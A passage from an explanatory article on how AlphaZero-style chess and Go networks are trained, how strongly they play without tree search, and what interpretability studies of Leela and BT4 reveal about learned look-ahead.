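The sum is the average value of playing by y. KL(P, y) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far y is from the network's prior P and is zero when the two are equal. The multiplier λ sets the size of the penalty for departing from the prior. For a total of N visits and m legal moves, λ = c√N / (m + N), so the penalty shrinks as the search accumulates visits, and the target can move further from the prior to raise the average value.

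In the example with three moves, Grill and colleagues add one to each move's visit count to avoid dividing by zero, so the visits of 5, 3 and 1 become shares of 0.50, 0.33 and 0.17. With λ = 0.375, the exact solution gives ideal shares of about 0.43 for A, 0.51 for B and 0.06 for C. Only B, the move that the selection rule picked, has less than its ideal share. Grill and colleagues proved that the rule never selects a move that already has more than its ideal share. Each simulation therefore pushes the visit shares towards the exact solution.

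By 800 visits, λ is only about 0.05. If the three values had stayed at 0.10, 0.40 and 0.00, the solution would then be 0.10, 0.89 and 0.01, with little of the original preference for A left. In a real search the values keep changing, so the solution that the visit shares follow changes too. If the solution stayed fixed, no visit share would end up more than (m − 1) / (m + N) away from it, which is about 0.035 for m = 30 legal moves and N = 800 simulations.

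The proof also shows that visit counts are a poor target when the search runs few simulations. With five simulations, every share is a multiple of one fifth, at most five moves get any visits, and the shares barely reflect a discovery made in the last simulation. Grill and colleagues replaced the visit shares with the exact solution in a scaled-down version of MuZero and tested it on the video game Ms. Pac-Man. At five simulations per move, scores improved considerably, mainly because the network had a better target to learn from. At 50 simulations, using the exact solution as the target made no noticeable difference.

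Several model-free methods solve a mathematically similar problem at each update, balancing higher value against staying close to the previous policy. The main difference is that they estimate the values from past experience, while AlphaZero gets them by searching from the current position.

### Learning from a finished engine

Supervised distillation, in which a network learns to reproduce the judgements of a finished engine, is a simpler route. Ruoss and colleagues, who used Stockfish as the teacher, compared three kinds of target. In the example with three moves, they would be:

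- the engine's best move, here B, with everything else counted as wrong;
- the value of the position, as a percentage chance of winning;
- a separate value for every legal move, for instance 55% for A, 70% for B and 50% for C.

For the two kinds of value, they divided the range from 0% to 100% into 128 equal bins and trained the network to predict the right bin.

Training the network on only the best move loses the most information, since the network doesn't learn whether A was nearly as good or lost immediately. A value for every move preserves more than AlphaZero's visit shares. A share of 0.7 for B indicates that B was better than the alternatives, but not whether the position is winning or hopeless. AlphaZero's network has to learn that from the results of games.

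In distillation the teacher, here Stockfish, doesn't improve as the student learns. The positions come from human games, so the student also gets no extra practice in the positions that its own mistakes lead to. In AlphaZero's loop, by contrast, the network influences both the quality of the targets and the choice of positions. Distillation is easier to study because the data stay fixed while researchers vary the network. The boundary between the two routes is not sharp, though, because Stockfish 16 evaluates positions with a small network that its developers trained on the judgements of an earlier Stockfish.

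### Learning with no search to imitate

A network can also learn from the results of its own moves alone. REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method, makes the moves played in won games more probable and those played in lost games less probable. A single game is weak evidence because all of the winner's moves get the same credit, including blunders. Good moves only stand out over very many games. In our example, the network would play A in 60% of its games and B in 30%, and would have to learn from the results that B does better, whereas one search compares the two directly.

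Anthony and colleagues compared expert iteration with REINFORCE in Hex, giving both the same trained starting network and the same number of network evaluations. Expert iteration learned faster and produced stronger players. They attribute this to the fact that search examines several replies to each move, so the plans it finds don't depend on the weaknesses of one particular opponent. The comparison covers only one policy-gradient method on a small board, and more recent methods are considerably better. Model-free training can also produce capable players of planning games, such as the Sokoban agent that Bush and colleagues examined in 2025, which learned without any search.

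More recently, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) question in *Beyond Search-Imitation* whether a network that will play without search should learn from it, for two reasons. First, the moves the network is trained to imitate may not suit it. A sacrifice that needs five precise follow-up moves, for example, may be right only for a player who will search before each of them. Second, a network playing on its own reaches positions that rarely arise when a search chooses the moves.

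To correct both, Miłosz and colleagues took a trained Leela network and let it play against itself with no search at all. After each move they computed the advantage

A = (1 − v(s′)) − v(s)

where v(s) is the network's estimate of the player's expected score before the move, now on a scale from 0 to 1, and v(s′) is its estimate of the opponent's expected score afterwards. If v(s) is 0.55 and v(s′) is 0.35, the move has an advantage of 0.65 − 0.55 = +0.10, and training makes it more probable. A penalty stops the network from abandoning any move that the original network considered promising. Without a restraint of this sort, the network ended up playing a single line over and over.

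After about 2,000 training steps, the network solved 94.9% of 100,000 chess puzzles, up from 93.9%, and 81% of a set of forced mates in four, up from 77%. Its playing strength stayed the same or rose slightly. Almost all the newly solved puzzles were ones where the original network had ranked the right move second or third. The extra training didn't help on puzzles where the original network had given the right move a probability below about 0.05.

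These results suggest that a network trained to imitate a search ends up slightly weaker than it could be, and that it can recover some of that strength by practising under the conditions in which it will play. They don't show that search is unnecessary, because the network had learned from search before the experiment began and the penalty kept it close to what it had learned.

### What the target keeps and what it loses

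Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) explain in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* that Leela's network trains on the same two targets as AlphaZero's. A search of 800 simulations may add several hundred positions to its tree, with visit counts and values for each. The policy's loss uses only the root position and one number per legal move. Anthony and colleagues mention that each of their expert's plans takes up well under a kilobyte, which made it easy to run searches on many machines at once.

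The visit shares record which move the search chose and, roughly, how close the alternatives came. They leave out the opponent's replies, the depth at which the search found something decisive, and the order in which it considered the moves. Suppose B got 70% of the visits in one position because it wins a knight by force in three moves, and 70% in another because it improves a weak pawn. B's target is the same in both positions. The target also doesn't show whether the search favored A before switching to B.

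A network can learn from more of the search than this. Molfetta, Kwan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning*, turned the searches of game-playing programs into written explanations and trained language models on them. Each explanation describes what happens on the board after the chosen move, usually one alternative and, where available, a reply by the opponent. One small model's win rate in games it had not trained on rose from 15% to 45%. The explanations leave out most of the tree, and Molfetta and colleagues did not train the models to reproduce the search's internal computations. But the explanations do include some of the consequences that made one move better than another, and AlphaZero's network is given none of these.

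The loss depends only on the network's output, so pattern recognition and calculation have the same loss if they produce the same probabilities. The network can also fail to match its target. Sandmann and colleagues found puzzles in which Leela's network ranks the wrong move above the right one, although its training target would put almost all the weight on the right one. Training favors look-ahead only where it improves the network's predictions and fits within its layers. The network isn't trained on the steps of MCTS, so if it does look ahead, it has learned its own method, which may look nothing like a tree search.

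## How well do these networks play without search, and what does search add?

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) reports Elo ratings for DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero with and without tree search. The full program, searching for five seconds per move, was rated 5,185, while the network alone, always playing its most probable move, was rated 3,055.

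By the Elo formula, a player who is 2,130 points behind should score about one point in 210,000 games. Nobody played enough games to confirm this. The gap combines results against players of intermediate strength, and it shows little more than that the full program would practically always win. The full program also did a lot of search. In training, a version with a smaller network ran 1,600 simulations in about 0.4 seconds. At that speed, five seconds would allow about 20,000, although the larger network in the tournament was probably slower.

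AlphaGo Zero's network without search was still a strong player by the standards of two years earlier. AlphaGo Fan, which beat the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015, had a rating of 3,144 and ran its tree search on 176 graphics processors. The network's expected score against it, using one forward pass per move, was about 37%. AlphaGo Lee, which beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, in March 2016, had a rating of 3,739. The network's expected score against that version was only about 2%.

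The order in which AlphaGo Zero learned Go hints at what is hard for a network to learn. In a ladder, one player keeps threatening to capture a group of stones and the other keeps extending it, sometimes across the whole board. A single stone in the far corner can decide whether the group is captured. Human beginners learn ladders early because the sequence is easy to work out move by move. AlphaGo Zero learned them much later in its training, after many subtler ideas, which surprised Silver and colleagues.

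### The same comparison in chess

The best-known comparison in chess is a tournament that Ruoss and colleagues ran between eleven players, with 400 games for each pair. The players included Stockfish, AlphaZero and Leela with and without search, and the group's own transformers, the type of network behind modern language models. The table also gives the share of 10,000 chess puzzles for which each player found every move of the solution.

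| Player | Network runs per move | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, policy only | 1 | 1777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero, value only | about 30 | 1992 | 82.0% |
| AlphaZero, tree search | about 400 | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Leela, policy only | 1 | 2292 | 88.6% |
| Leela, value only | about 30 | 2418 | 95.9% |
| Leela, tree search | about 400 | 2858 | 99.6% |
| Transformer, 270 million parameters | about 30 | 2299 | 95.4% |
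| Stockfish 16, 50 ms per legal move | not comparable | 2711 | 99.8% |
| Stockfish 16, 1.5 s per position | not comparable | 2935 | 100.0% |

Without search, AlphaZero's policy network is 693 Elo points behind AlphaZero with 400 simulations, so it could expect to score about 2% against the version with search. Leela's policy network is 566 points behind Leela with search and could expect to score about 4%. In both cases, the search takes well under a second on modern hardware.

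The two policy networks differ greatly in strength, however. Leela's would score about 95% against AlphaZero's. AlphaZero's also solved fewer puzzles than GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, an older OpenAI language model that solved 66.5%. But AlphaZero's network has only 27.6 million parameters, and DeepMind built it to guide a search. A fast network can suit a search better than an accurate one because it lets the program examine more positions in the same time. AlphaZero's low policy-only rating is therefore weak evidence of how well a network designed to play alone could do.

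Leela's network also shows that a good network can make up for a lot of search. Against AlphaZero with 400 simulations, its expected score would be about 26% with no search and about 43% with a search one move ahead.

The transformer learned to predict Stockfish's evaluations. The Stockfish that supplied them is rated 2711 in the table, and the transformer's expected score against it is between 8% and 9%. Ruoss and colleagues conclude that a network can approximate a search-based engine remarkably well, but not yet perfectly.

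The size of these gaps depends on the opponents. Ruoss and colleagues also played Leela against other programs on Lichess, where it was rated 2620 with search and 2224 with its policy alone. With that 396-point gap, the policy alone would have an expected score of about 9% against the version with search. This is more than twice the figure from the tournament, but still a large advantage for search.

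### What counts as playing without search?

Three of the players in the table use no explicit tree search but run their networks about 30 times per move. The value-only versions of AlphaZero and Leela evaluate the position after each legal move, which is a search one move deep. This added 215 points to AlphaZero's policy and 126 to Leela's, or about 31% and 22% of their total gains from search.

The 270-million-parameter transformer differs slightly because it scores each legal move without taking the resulting board as input, but it still runs a separate forward pass for each move.

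Ruoss and colleagues also trained a small network, with 9 million parameters, to predict the best move directly in a single pass. It solved 65.7% of 1,000 puzzles, while a network of the same size that evaluated moves one by one solved 83.3%. The second network had far more training data, because each position supplies one best move but about 30 move evaluations. When Ruoss and colleagues gave both networks the same amount of data, they found that the difference in data explained much of the gap.

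On Lichess, the transformer also relied on a small separate program to detect draws by repetition, which occur when the same position arises three times. The transformer receives only the current position as input, so it can't detect these draws itself. The program checked whether the next move would cause one and, if so, set the move's value to 50%.

The second problem was that the transformer sometimes failed to finish off won games. In training, every position with a forced checkmate had the same value, 100%, whether the mate was two moves away or ten. When several moves all seemed certain to win, the network chose among them more or less arbitrarily. In one game, a smaller version could have forced mate in three moves but chose a line that took five. Because the network kept no record of its earlier moves, it could keep switching between winning plans until it made a mistake. To prevent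 this, Ruoss and colleagues had Stockfish check the position whenever the network gave all its top five moves a winning chance above 99%. If Stockfish also evaluated the position as winning, it picked the move.

Stockfish stepped in only when the game was virtually won, so it could not have rescued the network from bad positions. But converting a won position into a win is part of playing chess, and an engine with explicit search did some of the converting here.

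The dithering is at least partly due to the training target, which valued a mate in three and a mate in five equally, at exactly 100%. Even a perfect planner with that target would have had no reason to choose the shorter mate, so the dithering is weak evidence that the network doesn't plan. Most engines are programmed to favor shorter mates, which is easy to do in a search program.

### Is it grandmaster strength?

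Ruoss and colleagues describe the transformer's Lichess rating of 2895 against humans as grandmaster level. They offer three possible explanations for why it reached only 2299 against other programs on the site. Humans tend to resign lost positions, while programs play on, which gives the network a chance to spoil its win. Few humans on Lichess play against programs, so the two ratings may not be on the same scale. A chess master who reviewed the games also thought that the network makes occasional tactical mistakes, which programs punish more reliably than people do.

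Critics doubted that the rating against humans showed grandmaster-level play. A LessWrong post, *Skepticism about DeepMind's grandmaster level chess*, points out that a grandmaster needs a rating of 2500 from FIDE, the international chess federation, and suggests that Lichess ratings may run 200 to 300 points higher at equal skill, with an even larger gap at the top. If so, 2895 on Lichess might only just be grandmaster level, and 2300 might correspond to about 2000. The human opponents were also not a typical sample, because Lichess's normal matchmaking never pairs humans with bots, so they had to find the bot and challenge it.

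Two people from the DeepMind project replied in the comments. One wrote that the bot had beaten a grandmaster 6–0 in blitz and had lost only 2 of 365 games against humans of all levels. The post's author accepted this and added a note saying the bot was as good as described. But the results were unpublished, and so few losses against opponents of mixed strength don't determine a rating very precisely.

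Another commenter on the post raised a problem that more blitz games would not solve. Extra thinking time helps the network's opponent but not the network, because the network doesn't search. In blitz, a human has a few seconds per move and relies largely on intuition, which is the kind of play the network is best at. In a game lasting several hours, a grandmaster has time to calculate. The fairest description of the Lichess result is that the network plays at about grandmaster strength when its opponents have little time to search.

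The same doubt led Miłosz and colleagues, in August 2026, to call networks of this kind "master" strength rather than "grandmaster". They note that none of the networks has played at classical time controls, which would be necessary to settle a claim of grandmaster strength. Apart from online blitz, they found only one published record of games against a human, a five-game exhibition against a player rated 2100.

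### Stronger networks since ChessBench

The Leela network in the table is convolutional, so each layer combines information only from nearby squares, and information takes many layers to cross the board. Lc0's *Transformer Progress* (2024), from the team that develops Leela, reports that such networks often missed ideas involving pieces far apart. In a transformer, every square can use information from every other square in a single layer. According to Lc0, the policy of its strongest transformer, BT4, is nearly 300 Elo points stronger than that of its best convolutional network. Monroe (2024), in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, reports that the transformer design plays significantly better than AlphaZero's with an eighth of the computation.

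To compare its networks with DeepMind's transformer, Lc0 (2024) tested them on 1,000 hard Lichess puzzles, rated from 2200 to 2800. BT4's policy solved a larger share with one pass per move than DeepMind's transformer did with about 30 passes. In the Leela team's experience, looking one move ahead with the value network added about 150 points on puzzles. The comparison is weaker because the team evaluated its own networks, took DeepMind's scores from a published chart instead of running the transformer on the same puzzles, and used a special "optimistic" version of BT4's policy.

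BT4 compares less favorably in a later result on DeepMind's own set of 10,000 puzzles. Miłosz and colleagues report an accuracy of 93.5% in a single pass, well above the 88.6% of the older Leela policy in the table but a little below the transformer's 95.4%. BT4 may do relatively better on hard puzzles, or its optimistic policy may suit them better. Still, BT4, which has 191 million parameters, now comes close in a single pass to the accuracy that a larger network needed about 30 passes to reach in early 2024.

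*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of the new design. The design's policy-only rating of 2374 ± 37 is the starting point for the experiments by Miłosz and colleagues, whose best version was about 17 points stronger, equivalent to an expected score of 52%. The 2374 rating comes from a different comparison than the ChessBench tournament, so we can't conclude that BT4 is only 82 points stronger than the older Leela policy.

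The strongest engines still need search, even though their networks have improved. Monroe and colleagues report that the full Leela program, which uses search, gained over 100 points when its developers added Chessformer, and that it won major computer tournaments against Stockfish. In 2017, a more modern network design improved AlphaGo, which also uses search, by over 600 points, and combining its policy and value networks added about 600 more. Since a better network also makes the search stronger, the gap between the network alone and the full program can remain even while the network improves quickly.

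### Puzzle scores and playing strength

Puzzle scores are an unreliable guide to playing strength, though much of the evidence for strong play without search comes from puzzles because they take little compute and have definite answers. In the ChessBench table, Leela's policy and the 270-million-parameter transformer have almost the same rating, although the transformer failed fewer than half as many puzzles. The transformer also solves nearly as many puzzles as AlphaZero with search, but its rating is 171 points lower.

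Miłosz and colleagues deliberately separated puzzle-solving from playing strength. They trained BT4 for another 2,000 steps on puzzle solutions, leaving out the test puzzles. Its accuracy rose from 93.9% to 96.8% on 100,000 test puzzles, and from 60% to 68% on a set of very hard ones. In games against the original network, it won 169, drew 101 and lost 730, and its rating fell by 258 points.

They blame the positions it trained on, which came from a fixed collection rather than its own games. Every puzzle has a winning move, but most positions in a game don't, so a network trained only on puzzles may learn to prefer sacrifices that don't work. Similarly, DeepMind found with AlphaGo Zero that a network trained on expert human games predicted professional moves better than the self-taught network but played much worse.

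Puzzles better show where a network's play breaks down. Before doing any training of their own, Miłosz and colleagues tested BT4 on positions with a forced checkmate in one to five moves. To solve a mate in five, the network had to find all five of the winning side's moves, with one forward pass per move.

| Forced mate in | Solved by BT4's policy | Estimated chance of finding the first move |
|---|---|---|
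| 1 | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 2 | 98.8% | 99% |
| 3 | 92.6% | 94% |
| 4 | 77.2% | 83% |
| 5 | 58.0% | 75% |

Longer mates offer more chances to go wrong, so the scores in the middle column would fall even if every move were equally hard. The last column roughly corrects for this. After the right first move in a mate in five, the network faces a mate in four. If it solves these about as often as the mates in four in the test, its chance of finding the first move is 58.0 / 77.2, or about 75%. By this estimate, the first move gets harder to find as the mate gets longer, but the network still usually finds it when checkmate comes eight moves later, counting both players' moves. This is equally consistent with a network that looks a limited distance ahead and with one that has learned to recognise many attacking patterns but knows the long ones less well.

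### A larger network or a longer search?

A larger network and a longer search both use more computation, so we can compare how much each improves play. A small experiment by Alsakka (2026) isolates the effect of search by keeping the network fixed at 3.45 million parameters. Without search, the network had a rating of 2448 against a ladder of Stockfish opponents. Adding a tree search with 800 simulations raised this to 2734, and each further doubling of the search added about 55 points. At 12,800 simulations, the rating was 2967 and still rising.

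A lead of 55 points gives an expected score of 58%, close to the 56% win rate that Anthony and colleagues got in Hex by doubling the simulations of a search. Alsakka published the chess result on a computer chess forum, and its rating of 2448 on a Stockfish ladder is not comparable with the ChessBench ratings. The pattern of gains is more informative than the absolute numbers. The first few hundred simulations help most. After that, strength grows with the logarithm of the number of simulations, so each equal gain takes twice as many extra simulations as the one before.

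The three transformers of Ruoss and colleagues had tournament ratings of 2025 with 9 million parameters, 2259 with 136 million and 2299 with 270 million. Making the network 30 times larger therefore added 274 points, or about 56 per doubling in size. In the same tournament, running Leela's network about 400 times instead of once added 566 points, or about 65 per doubling in runs.

On these crude figures, doubling the network and doubling the search improve play by roughly the same amount. The estimate mixes different networks and training methods, and it uses an average even though the gains slowed, with the last doubling of the transformer adding only 40 points. It also leaves out training, and a larger network takes more compute to train and run, while a longer search needs no new training.

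Whether to put extra computation into training or search depends on how often the system has to decide. If training a stronger network takes a million more units of computation but saves one unit of search on every move, the savings match the extra training after a million moves. A company that serves millions of users would train the stronger network, whereas someone with one important game to play would do better to let the existing network search for longer.

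Another advantage of search is that a program can reserve it for decisive positions, whereas a feedforward network does the same amount of computation on every move.

### Unusual positions

A network trained on ordinary games might play badly in unfamiliar positions, while a search program can apply the rules to any board. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) tested how far this is true in *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*. They removed from the ChessBench data every position that can arise only after a pawn has been promoted, such as one where White has three queens or two bishops on squares of the same colour. They trained a transformer with 270 million parameters on the remaining data to predict Stockfish's best move in a single pass, then tested it on the kind of position they had removed, without restricting it to legal moves.

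On boards with too many pieces of one kind, 97.2% of the network's moves were legal. In puzzles that contained the forbidden arrangements, 99.6% were legal, and every illegal move was an attempt to move a piece that was shielding its own king from attack. The network completely solved 54.7% of these puzzles, compared with 58.8% of ordinary ones. It had never seen a board with three queens, but it could apply almost all it knew about how queens move and what they threaten.

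The most extreme test used boards with up to four white rooks and fifteen white knights against a lone black king. The network's moves were legal 90.2% of the time, but only 2% matched Stockfish's first choice. Mészáros and colleagues count this as a failure to adapt. The low agreement probably exaggerates the failure, because White is so far ahead that many moves win, and a sensible player could easily choose a different one from Stockfish.

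Whole games are a harder test, since the network must handle unfamiliar positions for many moves in a row. Mészáros and colleagues set up three tournaments against five weakened versions of Stockfish. In ordinary chess, the network came third out of six. In Horde, where White has 36 pawns and no king and Black wins by capturing them all, it came last, winning 76 of its 250 games as Black and 31 of 250 as White. Its opponent in Horde was a version of Stockfish adapted to the new rules, while the network's only clue that the rules had changed was the unusual board. The result therefore doesn't show whether the network was unable to plan for a new goal or lacked information about what the goal was.

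Chess960 is a cleaner test because it changes only the starting arrangement of the pieces and some details of castling. The network fell from third place to fifth. In ordinary chess it was rated 115 points above Stockfish at skill level 2, for an expected score of 66%, but in Chess960 it was rated 124 points below, for an expected score of 33%. Even a weakened Stockfish searches from whatever position it is given, so an unfamiliar opening affects it little.

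Against the mostly human players on Lichess, the network's performance dropped much less. It was rated above 48.5% of players in ordinary chess and 42.9% in Chess960. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that the change hurts humans too, because they also rely on memorised openings and familiar patterns. The network was weak, with a Lichess rating of about 1550, and a stronger one such as BT4 might adapt better. But people plan and still play worse in positions they don't recognise, so a network that plays worse in unfamiliar openings may also be planning.

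## Does the Leela Chess Zero network look ahead?

Leela's network does look ahead in some positions. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) found that one of Leela's networks represents the best move for its next turn and relies on it when choosing its current move. They switched off Leela's explicit search, so the look-ahead they observed happens within a single forward pass.

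The network is a transformer with 15 layers. "Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" gives its size as 109 million parameters, while Sandmann and colleagues, who later studied the same network, give about 95 million. The network keeps a separate list of 768 numbers for each of the 64 squares, and every layer updates these lists in two steps. First, 24 attention heads move information between squares. For every pair of squares, each head computes a weight, called the attention entry, that sets how much information one square receives from the other. Then a feed-forward step processes each square separately. After the last layer, the network scores each legal move using only the numbers for the square the piece leaves and the square where it lands.

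Jenner and colleagues guessed that the network might store information about future moves in the same way, on the squares those moves involve. They were right about the square where the piece lands, but the square it leaves seems to matter much less, and they don't know why.

### Puzzles that a weaker network can't solve

A strong player can choose many moves without looking ahead, so Jenner and colleagues looked for positions in which this should be hard. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning line of at least three moves: one by the player, the opponent's reply, and another by the player. They discarded every puzzle in which a tiny Leela network with 390,000 parameters gave any of the player's winning moves a probability above 10%. The large network had to give each of those moves at least 50%, because there is no reason to expect a network that misses the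 solution to represent it. The opponent's reply also had to be obvious even to the tiny network. This left about 22,500 puzzles, 2.5% of the original set.

In the main example, White moves a knight to g6, giving check. Black's only reply is to take the knight with a pawn, which opens the file in front of the black king. White then checkmates by moving a rook from d4 to h4. The knight move loses a piece unless White follows it with the rook move, so a player who finds it for the right reason must in some way take the rook move into account.

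### Three experiments

The first experiment used activation patching. For each puzzle, Jenner and colleagues generated a few hundred slightly altered boards, for example with one pawn added or removed. They picked an alteration that made the large network stop choosing the winning move but hardly affected the tiny network. In the knight example, the alteration is on h6, between h4 and the black king, where a piece blocks the rook's check and the sacrifice no longer works. They then copied the activations for one square in one layer from the altered board into a run on the original.

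In the early layers, patching h6 did the most damage, because it is the only square where the two boards differ. In the late layers, the most important square was g6, where the network reads the score of the knight move. In the middle layers, it was h4, which doesn't come into play until White's next turn.

The same pattern appeared across all the puzzles. Jenner and colleagues measured damage by the log odds of the correct move, log(p / (1 − p)), where p is its probability. In layer 10, patching the landing square of the third move lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, which would reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. As a demanding comparison, they took the most damaging of the 61 other squares in each puzzle, leaving out the altered square and the landing square of the first move. Patching that square lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average, which would reduce 50% to 37%.

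If the network stores information about the rook move on h4, it has to move that information to g6 before it scores the knight move. Jenner and colleagues found that one attention head, L12H12 (layer 12, head 12), often does this. They set to zero just one of the head's 4,096 attention entries, the one that carries information from the third move's landing square to the first move's. In more than 10% of puzzles, this lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5, equivalent to a fall from 50% to 18%. That is a striking effect for one of the network's roughly 1.5 million attention entries. Removing the head's other 4,095 entries together had a much smaller effect. In most puzzles, though, losing the single entry did less damage, and other heads may carry the same information.

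Jenner and colleagues also tested whether the network works out what a piece would do after it arrives. Some heads mainly connect squares that a particular type of piece could move between, and they identified 22 such heads for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. They blocked the heads matching the piece that makes the third move from carrying information out of that move's landing square. In the knight example, rook heads could still connect d4 to h4, but they could no longer connect h4 to the squares that a rook there would attack. They measured the effect only on puzzles whose solutions continue beyond the third move. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of these puzzles, while blocking the heads for other pieces, or blocking at a random square, made little difference. This is perhaps their most suggestive result, since the network seems to use a piece's attacking lines from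 a square the piece hasn't reached yet.

The last experiment used a probe to find out whether the activations reveal what the third move is. The probe gives each square y the score

score(y) = (U h(y)) · (V h(t)) + c

where h(y) is the network's list of numbers at y, h(t) is the list at the first move's landing square, and U, V and c are learned. The square with the highest score is the probe's guess for where the third move lands. After layer 12, the guess was right in 92% of puzzles that the probe hadn't trained on. A probe trained on a network with random weights reached only 15%.

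The three experiments support one another. The probe shows what the information is, the patching shows that the network uses it, and both point to the same squares. But the experiments cover only a small and unusual part of chess. In 83% of the selected puzzles, compared with 47% before selection, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the player's first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece. When the reply lands elsewhere, nearly all the effects are weaker, and the special entry in L12H12 matters less than the head's other entries combined. Jenner and colleagues also followed only one line of play in each puzzle, so they couldn't tell whether the network compares several. They identified some parts of the algorithm, but not yet enough for anyone to write a program that would choose the same moves.

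### Longer lines and rival lines

In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) applied the same methods to the fifth and seventh moves of a line, which are the player's third and fourth. Probes were less accurate for moves further ahead, and accuracy for the seventh move was low but still better than with a random network. Patching the landing square of the fifth move had a noticeable effect in most types of puzzle. Cruz concludes that the seventh move is close to the limit of what the network can represent.

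The effects depend heavily on the type of position. Cruz sorted the puzzles by which of their moves land on the same square. L12H12 matters most in puzzles like the knight example, where the opponent captures the piece that has just moved and the player's next move lands elsewhere. When all three moves land on different squares, no single head stands out. L12H12 is also more important when the line ends in checkmate, while L12H17, another head in the same layer, is more important when it doesn't.

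Cruz found some regularity in these results, although they could also suggest a set of special-purpose tricks. The third move's landing square matters most when the opponent has just captured the piece that made the first move. Likewise, the fifth move's landing square matters a great deal when the opponent has just captured the piece that made the third move, but it hardly matters when the fifth move merely lands where the opponent's last move did. Cruz therefore suggests that the network uses the same mechanism for moves at different distances. The evidence for the seventh move is thinner, because only about 2,200 puzzles were long enough.

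To test whether the network considers more than one line, Cruz selected 609 puzzles in which the network gave two first moves, the starts of lines A and B, a probability of about one half each. Patching the landing square of B's third move often made the network more likely to play A's first move, and patching the landing square of A's third move often made it more likely to play B's. The network therefore represents a continuation for both moves, and the probability it gives each move depends partly on that move's continuation.

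This is weaker evidence of comparison than it appears. The probabilities of all legal moves add up to 1, so lowering the probability of one of two equally likely moves automatically raises the other's. The network may score each line separately and combine the scores only when it converts them into probabilities. That would still be a form of comparison, since a search program can also score each move separately and play the one with the highest score. But this experiment gives no sign that the network uses what it finds in one line to decide how closely to examine another, as MCTS does.

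Cruz acknowledges that the experiments can't settle whether the network is truly planning or is matching patterns in a sophisticated way.

### A closer look at BT4

Jenner and Cruz decided in advance which squares and moves to examine. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (April 2026), Lin, Jin and colleagues tried to map the computation without choosing in advance what to look for. They studied BT4 instead of the older network.

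A single unit in a neural network is hard to interpret because it usually responds to many unrelated things. Lin and colleagues therefore trained a substitute for each attention and feed-forward step in BT4. Each substitute approximates the original step with a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Many features have a recognisable meaning, such as "a square that my bishop can reach" or "a square on a rank that the enemy rook covers". Three chess players rated the features for consistency on a scale from 1 to 5. Features of the feed-forward steps averaged 4.15 and those of the attention steps 3.73, compared with 2.05 for ordinary units.

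To find out which features lead to a particular move, Lin and colleagues suppressed the active features one by one and recorded how the move's probability changed. They then measured how suppressing each important feature affected the later ones. This produced a diagram of influences from the board to the move, which they call a reasoning pathway.

The main case study examines a mistake by BT4. White can checkmate immediately by capturing the h7 pawn with the queen, but BT4 gives this move a probability of only 28.8% and prefers a pawn capture on g7, at 35.8%. The pathway for the queen move represents sensible reasons to play it. The queen is safe on h7 because a white bishop on d3 protects it, and three features carry that information from d3 to h7. Cutting the connections between the two squares lowered the probability of the mate only to 23.4%, probably because other features carry similar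 information.

BT4's choice of move also depends on the fact that Black's rook does not defend h7. When Lin and colleagues copied the feature for the enemy rook's coverage from g7 to h7, as if the rook did defend h7, the probability of the queen move fell to 9.3%. A chess player would similarly be less likely to play the move if the rook defended that square.

A white pawn on g2 seems to make BT4 less likely to choose the queen move, even though the pawn has nothing to do with the mate. Removing the pawn raises the move's probability to 91.7%. Leaving the pawn on the board but suppressing the feature that detects it raises the probability to 90.6%. Lin and colleagues trace this effect to defensive features that the network weights too heavily. A program that tried each move and checked for mate would not be affected by the pawn. Such mistakes are rare, but this one shows that BT4 can weigh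 a forced win against general considerations instead of treating it as decisive.

Lin and colleagues also compared the pathways of the two most probable moves in many positions. The 100 most influential features for each move overlapped by only 7% on average, and by less than 2% when the network was confident. In those confident positions, suppressing a feature changed later features on the same pathway by 67% on average, but features on the rival pathway by only 1.8%. These findings agree with the simplest interpretation of Cruz's result, that the network scores rival moves largely in parallel and compares them only at the end.

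In their BT4 study, Lin and colleagues do not dispute the earlier findings, and they report finding the same kind of look-ahead in another position, with a more complete chain of computation. Still, most of the features they name and check describe the current board or threats one or two moves away. Their detailed case is a mate in one, so it provides little evidence about how BT4 handles longer lines.

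### Solutions that the network finds and then drops

Sandmann and colleagues used a method called the logit lens to examine what the network would play if it stopped partway through. They removed the contributions of all layers after a chosen point and passed the result to the network's usual output. The resulting players' Elo ratings rise steeply to about 1,000 after layer 5 (the layers run from 0 to 14), then only slightly, to 1,117 after layer 11. The last three layers account for about 60% of the total gain, raising the rating to 2,268. L12H12 is in the first of these layers, so the biggest improvement comes at about the point where information about future moves reaches the present one. The low ratings in the middle layers may partly reflect the method, because training never required those layers to produce moves by themselves.

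One of their puzzles has the same combination as the knight example with the colours reversed. Black sacrifices a knight on g3, a pawn takes it, and a rook gives mate on h6. Before the first layer, the network mostly favors queen moves. It then favors moves that win material, and after layers 9 and 10 it favors a queen check that loses the queen. After layer 12, it gives 52% probability to moving the rook to h6 without first sacrificing the knight. By the end, it gives 88% to the knight sacrifice.

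Sandmann and colleagues interpret the early rook move as a positional idea, such as pinning a pawn. But the same move comes later in the solution, as its third move. If the network stores future moves on their landing squares, the lens may have detected the rook move while the network was still using it to evaluate the sacrifice. One puzzle isn't enough evidence to choose between these explanations.

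Sandmann and colleagues call a puzzle forgotten when a middle layer ranks the correct move first but the final output doesn't. Using selection criteria like those of Jenner and colleagues, they found 8,648 forgotten puzzles, compared with 23,601 that the network solved. About 46% of the forgotten puzzles end in checkmate. The correct line involves a sacrifice in 87% of them, and the network plays a quiet move instead in 68%.

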